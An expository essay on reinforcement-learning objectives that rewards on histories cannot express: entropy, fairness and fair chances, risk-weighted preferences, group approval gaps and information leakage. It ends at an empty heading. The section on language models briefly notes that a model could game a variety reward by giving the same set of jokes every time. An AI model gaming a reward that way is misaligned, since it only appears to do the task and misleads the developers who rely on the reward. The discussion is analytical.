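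*Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) treats maximising entropy as one example of a general-utility problem, in which the objective is a function F of how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state. Another example is imitation, where the agent should visit states about as often as a demonstrator did. If F is linear, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. If F is concave, as entropy is, researchers often call the problem "convex", because maximising a concave function is the same as minimising a convex one.

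The visitation distribution of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of the policies' visitation distributions, so a non-linear F usually gives a non-linear objective. For example, a policy that always stays in one room has a visitation entropy of 0, but an even mixture of staying in room 1 and staying in room 2 has an entropy of log 2. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it, does not hold for non-linear objectives. The value of visiting a state then depends on how often the policy visits it in other runs.

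The variance penalty and CVaR are each the highest value that a family of linear objectives can reach. A concave objective is the lowest value that such a family can reach. For outcome entropy,

H(D) = the minimum over q of E[−log q(h)],

where q can be any distribution over histories. Each fixed q gives an ordinary reward on histories, and the minimum occurs when q equals D. Maximising the objective is therefore like a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward that makes this policy score lowest. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier methods for concave utilities in these terms. The game also explains why the frozen reward is useless on its own. In rock–paper–scissors, an opponent who plays each move a third of the time makes all your replies equally good. The frozen reward is the equivalent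 strategy for the player who chooses rewards, and it makes all policies equally good.

Practical methods therefore recompute the reward as the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues use a "pseudo-reward", which they find by solving a problem like the game above. This avoids estimating the visitation distribution directly, which takes a lot of data when there are many states. Under their assumptions, gradient ascent approaches the best policy, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

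Milosevic and Scherf describe the general principle geometrically. If F is differentiable, the problem is approximately linear near the current policy, and the reward for taking an action in a state is the derivative of F with respect to how often the agent does so. Actor–critic algorithms can use this reward, even though it changes with the policy, because they improve the policy in small steps, using estimates of how good its actions are. But Q-learning, which estimates the values of the best policy directly, needs modification, because the best policy for the current reward is not the best policy for F.

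For an objective that includes the entropy of visits, Milosevic and colleagues derive a reward that contains −log ν − 1, where ν is how often the current policy takes that action in that state. Rarer visits therefore receive a higher reward. Each update holds this reward fixed and penalises divergence from the current policy, and the reward is then recomputed. If A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 and the penalty is twice the KL divergence, one update changes the probabilities to 0.74, 0.19 and 0.07. Further updates approach the optimum instead of jumping to "always C". At the optimum, no change of policy would increase the expected value of the fixed reward, and the penalty keeps the policy where it is. They guarantee convergence only if the objective satisfies a smoothness condition, and they note that the guarantee fails when neural networks approximate the policy.

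### Variety within one run

The entropy of a single run's visit counts is a different objective. Each history determines this entropy, so its expected value is linear in the distribution over histories, and an agent with memory can receive it as a reward. The table compares four policies for an agent that spends four steps in two rooms and can choose its room at every step.

| Policy | Entropy of histories | Entropy of average visits | Average entropy of one run's visits |
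|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in room 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once, then stay in that room | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Start in room 1 and alternate | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 2.77 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The agent that tosses one coin has the highest possible entropy of average visits, although it visits only one room in each run. The alternating agent visits both rooms in every run, but all its runs are identical. A designer who wants diversity therefore has to decide whether it is needed within runs or across them.

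Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* that researchers often optimise the wrong objective. Most work on convex problems applies F to the average visits, which an agent matches exactly only over infinitely many runs. But a robot or a trading system may get only one run after training, so its objective should be the expected value of F applied to that run's visits. The first objective uses F as an outer function, and the second uses it as an inner function. When F is concave, the outer version is never lower than the inner one, so it can make a policy look better than it will be in practice.

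Mutti and colleagues also bound how much an agent can lose by optimising the average-visits objective when it will be judged on n runs. If F does not change too steeply, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They note that the loss in a particular environment may be much smaller than the bound.

One can optimise the single-run objective by using state augmentation directly, building a larger decision process whose states are the histories so far. The reward is 0 until the run ends, when it is F of the run's visit frequencies. As with any reward on histories, some deterministic policy is optimal.

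Policies without memory can do worse than policies with memory. Suppose an agent starts in a hall and is moved at random to the left or right room, with equal probability. It then returns to the hall and chooses one of the two rooms. To spread its visits as evenly as possible, it should choose the room it hasn't seen. An agent that remembers the first room can do this, visiting the hall twice and each room once, for an entropy of 1.04 nats. An agent that knows only that it is in the hall picks the same room again half the time, whatever rule it follows, so its average entropy is 0.87 nats.

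Using this memory can require a lot of computation. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard in general, even when the environment is known. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, and can reach about 60 million with three states, two actions and ten steps. For entropy, however, the agent only needs to remember how many times it has visited each state. There are 66 ways to divide ten visits among three states, though this number still grows quickly as states are added.

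Mutti and colleagues extend the analysis to a few runs whose visits are counted together. If the agent does the runs in sequence and remembers the earlier ones, the problem is equivalent to one long run. If copies of the agent act in parallel without communicating, they may have to randomise. Suppose two copies each choose one of two rooms, and the goal is to cover both. They always choose the same room if they follow the same deterministic policy, but cover both rooms half the time if each tosses a coin.

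### Lost variety in language models

Suppose a developer trains a language model with a reward of 1 for each correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for each incorrect one. If there are ten different correct solutions, a model that always gives the same one gets the same reward as a model that varies between them. If one solution had a slightly higher reward than the others, always giving that one would be optimal. Rewarding each answer separately therefore provides no incentive to preserve variety.

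*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about evaluation. When a model's outputs collapse into a narrow range, scoring them individually cannot detect the collapse, because the repeated outputs score well. It shows up only in properties of the whole distribution, such as diversity.

Several recent experiments found that variety falls during training:

- *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first generated token fell steadily. The diversity of the answers' meaning and style also fell while reward rose.
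- *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with lower entropy tended to give less diverse answers.
- *UloRL* (2025) found that entropy gradually declined in all three models it trained with a standard method.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one training run of a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

These entropy figures measure how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes this from the entropy of the distribution over complete trajectories. A fall in these figures may mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, uses less redundant wording, or has lost useful ways of solving the problem. The paper therefore groups correct answers by strategy and checks whether the distribution over strategies has narrowed. It calls the narrowing harmful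 only if the model also succeeds less often over many attempts or does worse on unfamiliar problems.

The linearity of the reward permits this loss of variety but does not fully explain it. The reward doesn't determine how often the model gives each of several equally good answers, so that depends on the training algorithm. *UloRL* tested the algorithm's effect by excluding from training the tokens in correct answers that the model already predicted with high probability, and entropy rose instead of falling. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* identifies three other influences on entropy: the limit on how far each update can move the policy, the reuse of answers from earlier versions of the model, and the diversity of the training data.

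A divergence penalty should in theory preserve some variety, because at its optimum two answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. But small differences in reward can have large effects. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds relative to another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that entropy bonuses and divergence penalties can also make training unstable or limit how much the reward improves. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), an entropy term with a fixed coefficient is not enough to prevent collapse.

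The reward itself may also favour uniformity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the loss of diversity to human annotators, who tend to prefer familiar text to unusual alternatives. It describes a prompting method called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and their probabilities in a single response. All five jokes belong to the same history, so a reward on histories can measure how much they differ. However, a model could earn the maximum reward for variety by giving the same five jokes every time. To detect this repetition, the designer would have to score several responses together.

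## Fair chances and the dispute over independence

Fairness is another reason to want an agent to randomise. Suppose a clinic has one dose of a medicine, and two patients, Ada and Ben, need it equally and would benefit equally. Half a dose does nothing. Many people would think it better to toss a coin than to simply give the dose to Ada or to Ben, even though one patient goes without in every case.

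This preference fails the equal-options test, so no reward on histories can express it. But a clinic that tosses a coin seems fair rather than mistaken, unlike an agent that foolishly seems to turn down a payment to reduce its variance. The example has therefore become one of the main objections to requiring that sensible goals satisfy independence.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

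The dispute began with a theorem about groups. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered an impartial observer who ranks lotteries over what happens to everybody. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that the observer's do too. He also assumed Pareto indifference, which means that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. As Mongin (1994) states the result, the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

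u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The proof is short for two people. Let each patient's utility be 1 with the medicine and 0 without it, and let W(1, 0), W(0, 1) and W(0, 0) be the observer's utility when only Ada gets a dose, only Ben does, or nobody does. Take any lottery that gives Ada an expected utility of x and Ben an expected utility of y, where x + y is at most 1. Ada and Ben are both indifferent between this lottery and one that treats Ada alone with probability x, Ben alone with probability y, and otherwise nobody. By Pareto indifference, the observer is indifferent too. Since the observer's utility is linear, the lottery is worth

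xW(1, 0) + yW(0, 1) + (1 − x − y)W(0, 0),

which is a constant plus a fixed multiple of x and a fixed multiple of y. If x + y is more than 1, mixing the lottery evenly with "treat nobody" halves both numbers, and the same formula follows.

An observer who treats Ada and Ben alike gives them equal weights and so ranks lotteries by total expected utility. Harsanyi took this as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off people are. Mongin argues that at least one of Sen's major objections can be answered but leaves several questions of interpretation open.

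In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's paper, Diamond objected to the observer's independence axiom. He was willing to accept the axiom for a person's own choices but not for society's, because society may also care about how it reaches an outcome. His example is the one above, in which two people have equal claims to an indivisible good. The table adds a case in which a coin decides whether both patients get a dose or neither does.

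| Option | Ada's chance | Ben's chance | Expected benefit to whoever ends up worse off | Expected benefit to whoever has the lower chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the dose to Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the dose | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Toss a coin to treat both or neither | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If a and b are the benefits to Ada and Ben, the fourth column is E[min(a, b)] and the fifth is min(E[a], E[b]). The fourth column measures fairness ex post, by the outcome. With a single dose it is always 0, because one person goes without. The fifth column measures fairness ex ante, by people's chances before the draw, and it is higher when the clinic tosses a coin. The minimum is inside the expectation in the fourth column and outside it in the fifth, so only the ex post measure is linear.

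A designer could therefore keep independence by measuring fairness ex post, but this conflicts with Pareto indifference. Ada and Ben are each indifferent between the last two rows of the table, since both rows give each of them a ½ chance of treatment, but the ex post measure favours the last row. The measure can also favour an option that both patients like less. If the chance of treating both patients falls to 45%, Ada and Ben both prefer the coin toss for a single dose, but the ex post measure gives 0.45 to "both or neither" and 0 to the toss. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any linear objective other than a weighted sum of individual utilities violates Pareto indifference.

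Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress another weakness of the theorem, that it doesn't extend well to a setting where people have their own probabilities. Suppose the clinic could give the dose to whoever arrives first tomorrow, and Ada and Ben are each 80% sure of arriving first. Both prefer this to a coin toss, although exactly one gets the dose either way and no single set of probabilities makes the expected total higher. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that everybody agrees on the probabilities.

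Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain the preference for the coin by suggesting that chances have diminishing marginal value, so a 50% chance of the medicine is worth more than half as much as the medicine itself. If a chance p is worth √p, for example, the toss is worth 2 × √½ ≈ 1.41, while giving the dose to either patient outright is worth 1.

Their account also covers a case in which the coin toss wastes some of the dose. Suppose the clinic can either give the full dose to Ada or toss a coin between Ben and a third patient, Cleo, which wastes a small share ε of the dose. Treating Ada is better than treating either Ben or Cleo with the smaller dose. But if a chance p of the smaller dose is worth (1 − ε)√p, the toss is worth 1.41(1 − ε), which is more than the value of treating Ada, 1, as long as ε is below about 0.29. The clinic then prefers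 a mixture of two options to a third option that is better than both. Under a reward on histories, the mixture's expected return would be lower than Ada's, because it would be the average of two lower returns. The conflict with independence is therefore not only about how to break ties.

### Taking turns

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives a list of rewards at each step, such as one for each person. The designer can apply a measure of fairness to each run's totals and then average the results, or apply it to the expected totals. Bowling and colleagues mention a proof that lists of Markov rewards can express goals that a single Markov reward cannot, but point out that these extra goals violate at least one of their axioms. Whether memory can help depends on which axiom a fairness goal violates.

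Suppose the clinic receives two doses, one after the other, and wants each patient to get one. If the left button treats Ada and the right button treats Ben, this problem has the same structure as the two-room task, and remembering one bit is enough. Researchers call such goals non-Markovian fairness. They violate the axiom about time but not independence.

With more doses, the agent needs a counter for each patient. The table compares four ways of allocating ten doses.

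| Rule | Lower of the two expected totals | Expected value of the lower total |
|---|---|---|
| Give all ten to Ada | 0 | 0 |
| Toss once for all ten | 5 | 0 |
| Toss separately for each dose | 5 | 3.77 |
| Alternate, starting with Ada | 5 | 5 |

The second column is the same for a clinic that gives everything to the winner of one toss and a clinic that alternates. A designer who wants both patients to receive doses in every run should use the third column. It is linear, and an agent with two counters can receive it as a reward of 1 whenever the lower total rises. Alternating earns 5 under this reward and involves no randomness.

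If there is an eleventh dose, the agent can use the counters to ensure that each patient gets at least five, but the lower total is five whoever gets the extra dose. The agent then faces Diamond's problem, because always giving the extra dose to Ada earns as much reward as tossing a coin for it. A record of past allocations helps only when later allocations can compensate for earlier ones.

### Including the coin toss in the outcome

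A defender of independence can agree that coin tosses are useful because they prevent favouritism and may leave the loser less resentful. But a reward could include these effects, and Diamond's example is meant to be a counterexample to independence even without them.

The philosopher John Broome gave a stronger reply. If it is unfair to pass over Ben without giving him a chance, that unfairness is bad for Ben, and a full description of the outcome should include it. "Ada gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Ada gets the dose because the clinic picked her" are then different outcomes. Suppose being passed over without a toss harms Ben by 0.2. The total benefit is 1 with the toss and 0.8 without it, so even a utilitarian should toss the coin. Broome can keep every axiom, because picking Ada or Ben directly no longer leads to the same outcomes as tossing the coin.

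Whether an agent can receive such a reward depends on what its history contains. Suppose the environment tosses a coin, and the agent sees the result before it allocates the dose. It has two fair rules, "heads for Ada, tails for Ben" and the reverse, and two unfair ones, "always Ada" and "always Ben". Let u be any reward on the four possible histories. The two fair rules have a combined expected return of

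½[u(heads, Ada) + u(tails, Ben)] + ½[u(heads, Ben) + u(tails, Ada)],

and the two unfair rules have exactly the same combined expected return, with the terms in a different order. So no reward can rank both fair rules above both unfair ones. Recording the toss is not enough, because the history "heads, Ada" looks the same whether Ada won a toss or would have received the dose anyway.

The designer can do better by making the agent announce, before the toss, who gets the dose on heads. The reward is 1 if the allocation matches the announcement and 0 if it doesn't. Both fair rules now earn 1, while an agent that always treats Ada earns ½ on average, because its allocation matches the announcement only half the time. If the agent can also choose between coins, the history must show that it used a fair one. Bradley and Stefánsson similarly conclude that human decision makers should avoid learning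 how the coin landed until they have decided who gets the good on each outcome.

This reward replaces Diamond's goal, "give people equal chances", with a slightly different one, "hold a fair draw and respect the result". An agent that always announces one rule and follows the opposite one gives Ada and Ben equal chances but earns 0. For many purposes, the designer may have wanted the second goal anyway, since patients can check a public draw more easily than a probability.

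The approach fails when the randomness is inside the policy. If a policy treats Ada with probability ½ and Ben with probability ½, its history records only who got the dose, and a policy that always treats Ada can produce the same history. Asking the agent to write down the probabilities it used doesn't help, because the note is another action, and an agent that always treats Ada could also write "½". If a separate random number generator makes and records the draw, it serves the same purpose as the visible coin, and the designer can use the reward for keeping to an announced rule.

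Including chances in outcomes also creates a technical problem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to every distribution over outcomes, including one in which "Ada gets the dose after winning a fair toss" is certain. But if that outcome were certain, the toss would not be fair. If the coin is part of the environment, the designer can avoid this problem by ranking only the distributions the agent can achieve. As shown earlier, this is enough for a reward to exist.

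### Does finer description make independence empty?

If a designer may add anything to the description of an outcome, every objective can satisfy independence. For example, suppose each run is labelled with the mean return m of the policy that produced it. A run with return g can then have the value g − λ(g − m)², and a policy's expected value is its mean return minus λ times the variance of its return. The variance-penalized objective now looks like an ordinary expected utility. Labels could do the same for entropy, CVaR or any other objective, so independence would not rule out any of them.

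Broome answers that two outcomes should have different descriptions only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Unfair treatment passes this test because a reasonable person can object to it even if they have lost nothing else. A label that merely names the policy doesn't pass, since nobody has a reason to care about it for its own sake.

The restriction gives independence some content again, but the axiom is no longer purely a matter of logic, because we have to decide what is worth caring about before we can tell whether a preference violates it. Someone who thinks that exposure to risk is bad in itself can ask for outcomes that include the risk. Broome has to allow this or reject it on grounds other than independence, so the axiom can't settle their disagreement. Bradley and Stefánsson defend the preference for fair chances whether we describe outcomes more finely or give up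 a dominance condition that plays the same role as independence.

A difference that passes Broome's test can affect a reward only if it also appears in the history. The chances that a policy's hidden randomisation gives Ada and Ben may be worth caring about without appearing in the history.

### The argument from dynamic consistency

Another defence of independence concerns how agents carry out plans. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, studied decision trees, which diagram an agent's successive choices and the chance events between them. He argued that an agent must satisfy independence if its behaviour in every such tree depends only on consequences. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, develops the approach further, again considering all finite trees and the smaller trees that remain after each step.

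Bradley and Stefánsson set out the assumptions behind arguments of this type. One assumption, which they call consequentialism, is that an agent's choice depends only on what can still happen, so it chooses the same way whenever it faces the same remaining decision tree. Another, called reduction, is that an agent values a plan the same as a single choice with the same results. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it preferred at the start.

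The three-patient case shows how these assumptions conflict with a preference for fair chances. Before the toss, the clinic prefers the plan "heads for Ben, tails for Cleo" to giving Ada the dose. Once the coin lands heads, the clinic can give Ben the slightly reduced dose or Ada the full one, and Ada is the better choice if only the future matters. The same is true of Cleo and Ada if the coin lands tails, so the clinic abandons its plan either way and Ada always gets the dose.

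How bad the outcome is depends on how the agent plans. A myopic agent tosses the coin and then ignores the result. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would ignore the result, so it gives the dose to Ada immediately instead of following the plan it prefers. A resolute agent tosses the coin and keeps to the plan.

In reinforcement learning, a planner that works backwards from the end of the run is sophisticated, because it treats its later choices as fixed when it makes earlier ones. An algorithm that scores complete policies and then runs the best one produces a resolute agent, since the policy already specifies what to do after heads. Dynamic inconsistency mainly threatens an agent that replans during the run and applies the same objective to the rest of it.

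### The mother and the second toss

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued against the assumption that only the future matters. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing. She tosses the coin and one child wins. If she then considered only what could still happen, she would face the same choice as before and want to toss again. The same would be true after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat.

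Machina expects a real mother to refuse the second toss and tell the loser that he has had his chance. On his view, a risk that somebody has borne still counts after it has passed, so an agent that violates independence should evaluate the rest of a plan together with the risks it has already run. Its preferences then stay the same throughout and it keeps to its plan, but it gives up consequentialism.

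Bradley and Stefánsson give a numerical reason for refusing a second toss. If the mother tosses again only when the first child wins, the second child has a ½ chance of winning the first toss and a further ¼ chance of winning the second. The first child's overall chance is then ¼ and the second child's is ¾, so the second toss would undo the fairness of the first. They also mention another possible explanation, that the winner now owns the treat and the loser no longer has a claim to it.

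They also explain why keeping to the plan can be rational for somebody who looks ahead. If having a fair chance benefits people in itself, even the loser keeps that benefit after the coin has landed. Ignoring the result would take the benefit away, because the loser would never really have had a chance. The decision maker therefore still has a reason to follow the plan after the toss, and can foresee this from the start. Their defence doesn't extend to every violation of independence. In one of their examples, somebody bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose mix of colours is only partly known, and learns something about the draw before choosing a colour. They find no lasting benefit in keeping to the original plan in that case.

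The example also shows why fair chances are difficult to capture with a reward. Whether it is fair to give the treat to the winner depends on what the mother would have done if the coin had landed the other way. If she would have given it to the same child, the toss gave the other child no chance. Even a complete history of the run includes only what happened, not what she would have done after the other result. The announcement in the clinic's version works because it adds that missing information to the history.

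Etchart (2002) argues that the usual arguments for independence from dynamic consistency depend on assumptions that are often left implicit. Someone who drops those assumptions can violate independence and still be dynamically consistent. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the independence axiom by considering the prospects that result from following plans. Bowling and colleagues note that people were at first sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's results because of the axiom, but they find the intuition behind it relatively powerful.

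Hammond's argument shows that a person who rejects independence must also give up something else, but not that this other thing is always worth keeping. If the mother considers only the future, she never stops tossing, which seems worse than violating independence.

### The Allais paradox

Independence can also be challenged with an example that involves only one person. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries. The choices are easiest to compare if a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 determines the prize.

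| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a million dollars. They also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of five million seems much better than an 11% chance of one million. No utility function allows both preferences. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. If A is better than B, then

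0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀,

and if D is better than C, the inequality is the other way round.

The table shows the argument for independence. A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and so do C and D. On those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Within each pair, the choice makes no difference if the ticket is above 11, so it is hard to see why the prize on tickets above 11 should affect which option is better. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, first made the same choices as most people. After setting out the tickets this way, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his mind.

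Many people keep their original preferences even after seeing the table. That alone doesn't show that the preferences are reasonable, since people also persist in arithmetic errors. Bowling and colleagues make a similar point about the reward hypothesis, that whether people's behavior violates the axioms is a separate question from whether their goals can be expressed rationally.

Some defenders of independence describe the outcomes more finely here as well. Getting nothing with B means having passed up a guaranteed million, which may be much worse than getting nothing with D. Suppose nothing is ordinarily worth 0, one million is worth 1 and five million is worth 2. B then has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.20 = 1.09, compared with 1 for A. For regret to make A better, getting nothing with B has to be worth less than −9. The regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as gaining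 one million is good, which seems like a lot. In a reinforcement learning task, the designer could include such a penalty, because the history records which options the agent had and which one it took.

### Buchak's risk-weighted preferences

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais preferences without changing the outcomes. In her theory, an agent has utilities and probabilities but also a risk function r, which determines how much weight it gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If the possible utilities are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ in increasing order, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, the value of a lottery is

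u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

This calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of that improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because an improvement with probability one half gets a weight of only one quarter.

| Option | Expected utility | Value with r(p) = p² |
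|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

With the same utilities as before, the cautious agent prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do. Going from 99% to certainty adds about 0.02 to the weight of an improvement, while going from 10% to 11% adds about 0.002. The agent therefore gives more weight to removing the last 1% of risk than to slightly raising the chance of an unlikely prize.

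Buchak argues that two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, but one may care more about avoiding the worst case and the other about having a chance of the best. Expected utility theory can describe caution only by changing the utilities, for example by making each extra dollar worth less than the one before. She thinks this misdescribes a person who values each extra dollar equally but dislikes the spread of possible outcomes. She sees no reason why people pursuing their own goals must all weigh the worst and best cases in the same way.

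The opposing view is that probabilities already determine the weights. *Risk*, a textbook chapter on the subject, gives a simple argument for expected utility, which is that a good decision rule should consider every possible outcome, not just the best, the worst or the likeliest, and weigh each in proportion to its probability. Buchak's rule also considers every outcome, but she disputes that the weights should be proportional to probability, and the argument assumes that they should.

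A more damaging objection is that the cautious agent may refuse free information. Suppose it can find out whether its ticket is among the first eleven before it chooses between A and B. If the ticket is one of them, A gives a certain million, worth 1, while B gives a 10/11 chance of five million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent chooses B. But if it foresees this, it values finding out first at 0.9901, the same as B, whereas choosing A without looking is worth 1. It would therefore pay a little to avoid finding out. An agent that maximises expected utility never has to pay to avoid free information that it can ignore.

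A resolute agent could look at the ticket and take the million anyway. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that whether the objection succeeds depends on what the agent ultimately wants. If the agent values a guarantee for its own sake, and not only for the prizes it leads to, the agent's behaviour over time doesn't show that it is irrational. The paper concludes that rationality allows more than expected utility theory does. But a guarantee seems a less obvious thing to value for its own sake than a fair chance. Ben can complain if the clinic ignores the toss, but nobody loses a claim when a person changes their mind about their own lottery ticket.

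*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians learned to do without, making possible a better description of the physical universe. The comparison fits the triangle of lotteries well, since independence makes its indifference lines straight and parallel. But dropping independence doesn't determine what should replace it. Risk functions, variance penalties and equal chances bend the lines in different ways, and each needs its own justification.

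CVaR is one of Buchak's objectives. Its risk function is 0 until p reaches 1 − τ, then rises linearly to 1. So if her defence covers risk functions of this shape, a designer who cares about the average of the worst runs has a reasonable goal that no reward on histories can express. If Savage was right, the designer should replace CVaR with an expected utility that penalises low returns. Even then, the clinic's problem would remain, because Diamond accepts independence for each patient's own choices and rejects it only when somebody has to choose between patients.

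## Properties of the policy that no single run shows

The record of one treatment doesn't show whether Ada and Ben had equal chances of getting the medicine. A single run doesn't show many other properties of a policy either. Some depend on the whole distribution over trajectories, such as whether a lender approves two groups of applicants at the same rate. Others don't depend on that distribution at all, such as what a robot would do in a room it never enters.

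### Equal approval rates

Suppose each run of a lending system deals with one applicant, who is equally likely to come from group 1 or group 2. The approval gap is the absolute difference between the groups' approval rates:

|P(approved, given group 1) − P(approved, given group 2)|.

A lender that approves only group 1 has an approval gap of 1, as does one that approves only group 2. An even mixture of the two approves half of each group, so its gap is 0. The approval gap therefore fails the equal-options test.

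No reward can rank both "approve everybody" and "approve nobody", which have no gap, above both "approve only group 1" and "approve only group 2", which have a gap of 1. This is true even though the history contains both the applicant's group and the decision. The calculation for the clinic's coin works here too, with the applicant's group in place of the coin. Under any reward, the first two policies have the same combined expected return as the last two. One bit of memory got around a similar problem in the two-room task because both presses happened in the same run. Memory doesn't help here because the lender deals with the two groups in different runs.

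Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result, which they compare to Harsanyi's theorem. If an objective depends on several expected rewards, a Markov reward can reproduce its ordering only if a weighted sum of those rewards does. The lender makes one decision per run, so a Markov reward can already use the whole history. A weighted sum of the approval rates must treat a higher rate for group 1 as always good, always bad or always irrelevant. But raising that rate narrows the gap between the groups until the two rates match, and widens it after that.

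Some measures of group fairness require equal ratios across groups, such as equal default rates among approved borrowers. Each group's default rate is the probability that an applicant is approved and then defaults, divided by the probability of approval. The policy affects both probabilities, so even a single group's default rate is a ratio of averages, like reward per unit of time.

A run could instead cover a whole year of applicants. The lender can then count its approvals, and a reward at the end of the year can depend on the gap in that year's approval rates. The table assumes 50 applicants from each group every year.

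| Lender's rule | Gap in approval probabilities | Average gap within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only group 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin each year and approve only the winning group | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin for each applicant | 0 | 0.08 |
| Approve exactly 25 applicants from each group | 0 | 0 |

A reward can express the last column, because each year's history determines that year's gap. This reward correctly penalises a lender that excludes a whole group every year, even if the excluded group changes. But it also ranks a strict quota above a coin toss for each applicant, although the coin toss gives every applicant the same chance and its small gaps are due to luck. The designer has to decide whether equal treatment means equal numbers or equal probabilities, and a reward can express only equal numbers.

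### Leaking a secret

Suppose an agent sees a secret bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and publishes a report of 0 or 1. The usual measure of leakage is the mutual information between the secret s and the report r:

Σ P(s, r) log₂[P(s, r) / (P(s)P(r))].

The leak is the mutual information between the secret bit and the agent's report. An agent that always reports the secret leaks 1 bit. So does an agent that always reports the opposite, since a listener can reverse the report. An even mixture of the two leaks nothing, because the report is then independent of the secret. An agent that reports the true bit with probability 0.9 leaks 0.53 bits, and one that does so with probability 0.75 leaks 0.19 bits.

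The same argument applies to leaking a secret bit. The policies "always report 0" and "always report 1" leak nothing, while "report the secret" and "report the opposite" both reveal the bit. Under any reward, the expected returns of the first two policies have the same sum as those of the last two, so no reward can rank both non-leaking policies above both leaking ones.

A penalty for letting an eavesdropper learn a secret measures leakage correctly only if the eavesdropper adapts to the agent's policy, and then the reward is no longer fixed in advance. If the eavesdropper instead takes every report at face value, the penalty depends only on the history, so it is a valid reward. But the agent can then avoid the penalty completely by always reporting the opposite of the secret, which still leaks a full bit to anyone who knows the rule.

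The leakage also depends on what the listener can see. The even mixture works like a one-time pad, a cipher that hides a message by combining it with random bits. But if the listener sees the coin toss that selected the rule, it can recover the secret every time. The relevant trajectory distribution is therefore the one over everything the listener observes, which may be less than the complete history.

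Often the simplest solution is to change what the agent observes, because an agent that never receives the secret can't leak it. This is harder for a lender, because information it needs, such as an applicant's address, may also reveal the applicant's group.

### Predictable behaviour

For some goals, choosing at random between two equally good policies is worse than following either one. Suppose a warehouse robot can pass people on the left or the right, and people need to know which side to expect. Always passing on the left and always passing on the right are equally good, but choosing a side at random each time is worse because people can't predict it.

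Subramani and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which a policy's score is the number of actions it never takes. A policy that always takes the same action scores 2, one that uses two actions scores 1, and one that uses all three scores 0. Like an entropy penalty, this score orders policies in a way that no reward on histories can reproduce.

This failure is less serious in practice than the lender's. A deterministic policy is always among the best, so the designer can pick a side, such as the left, and reward passing on it, and the trained robot will be predictable. But this reward ranks "always right" last, below the coin toss, which is less predictable. If a robot starts out passing almost always on the right, small improvements under this reward first make it less predictable, until it passes on the left half the time.

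### Requirements on sets of runs

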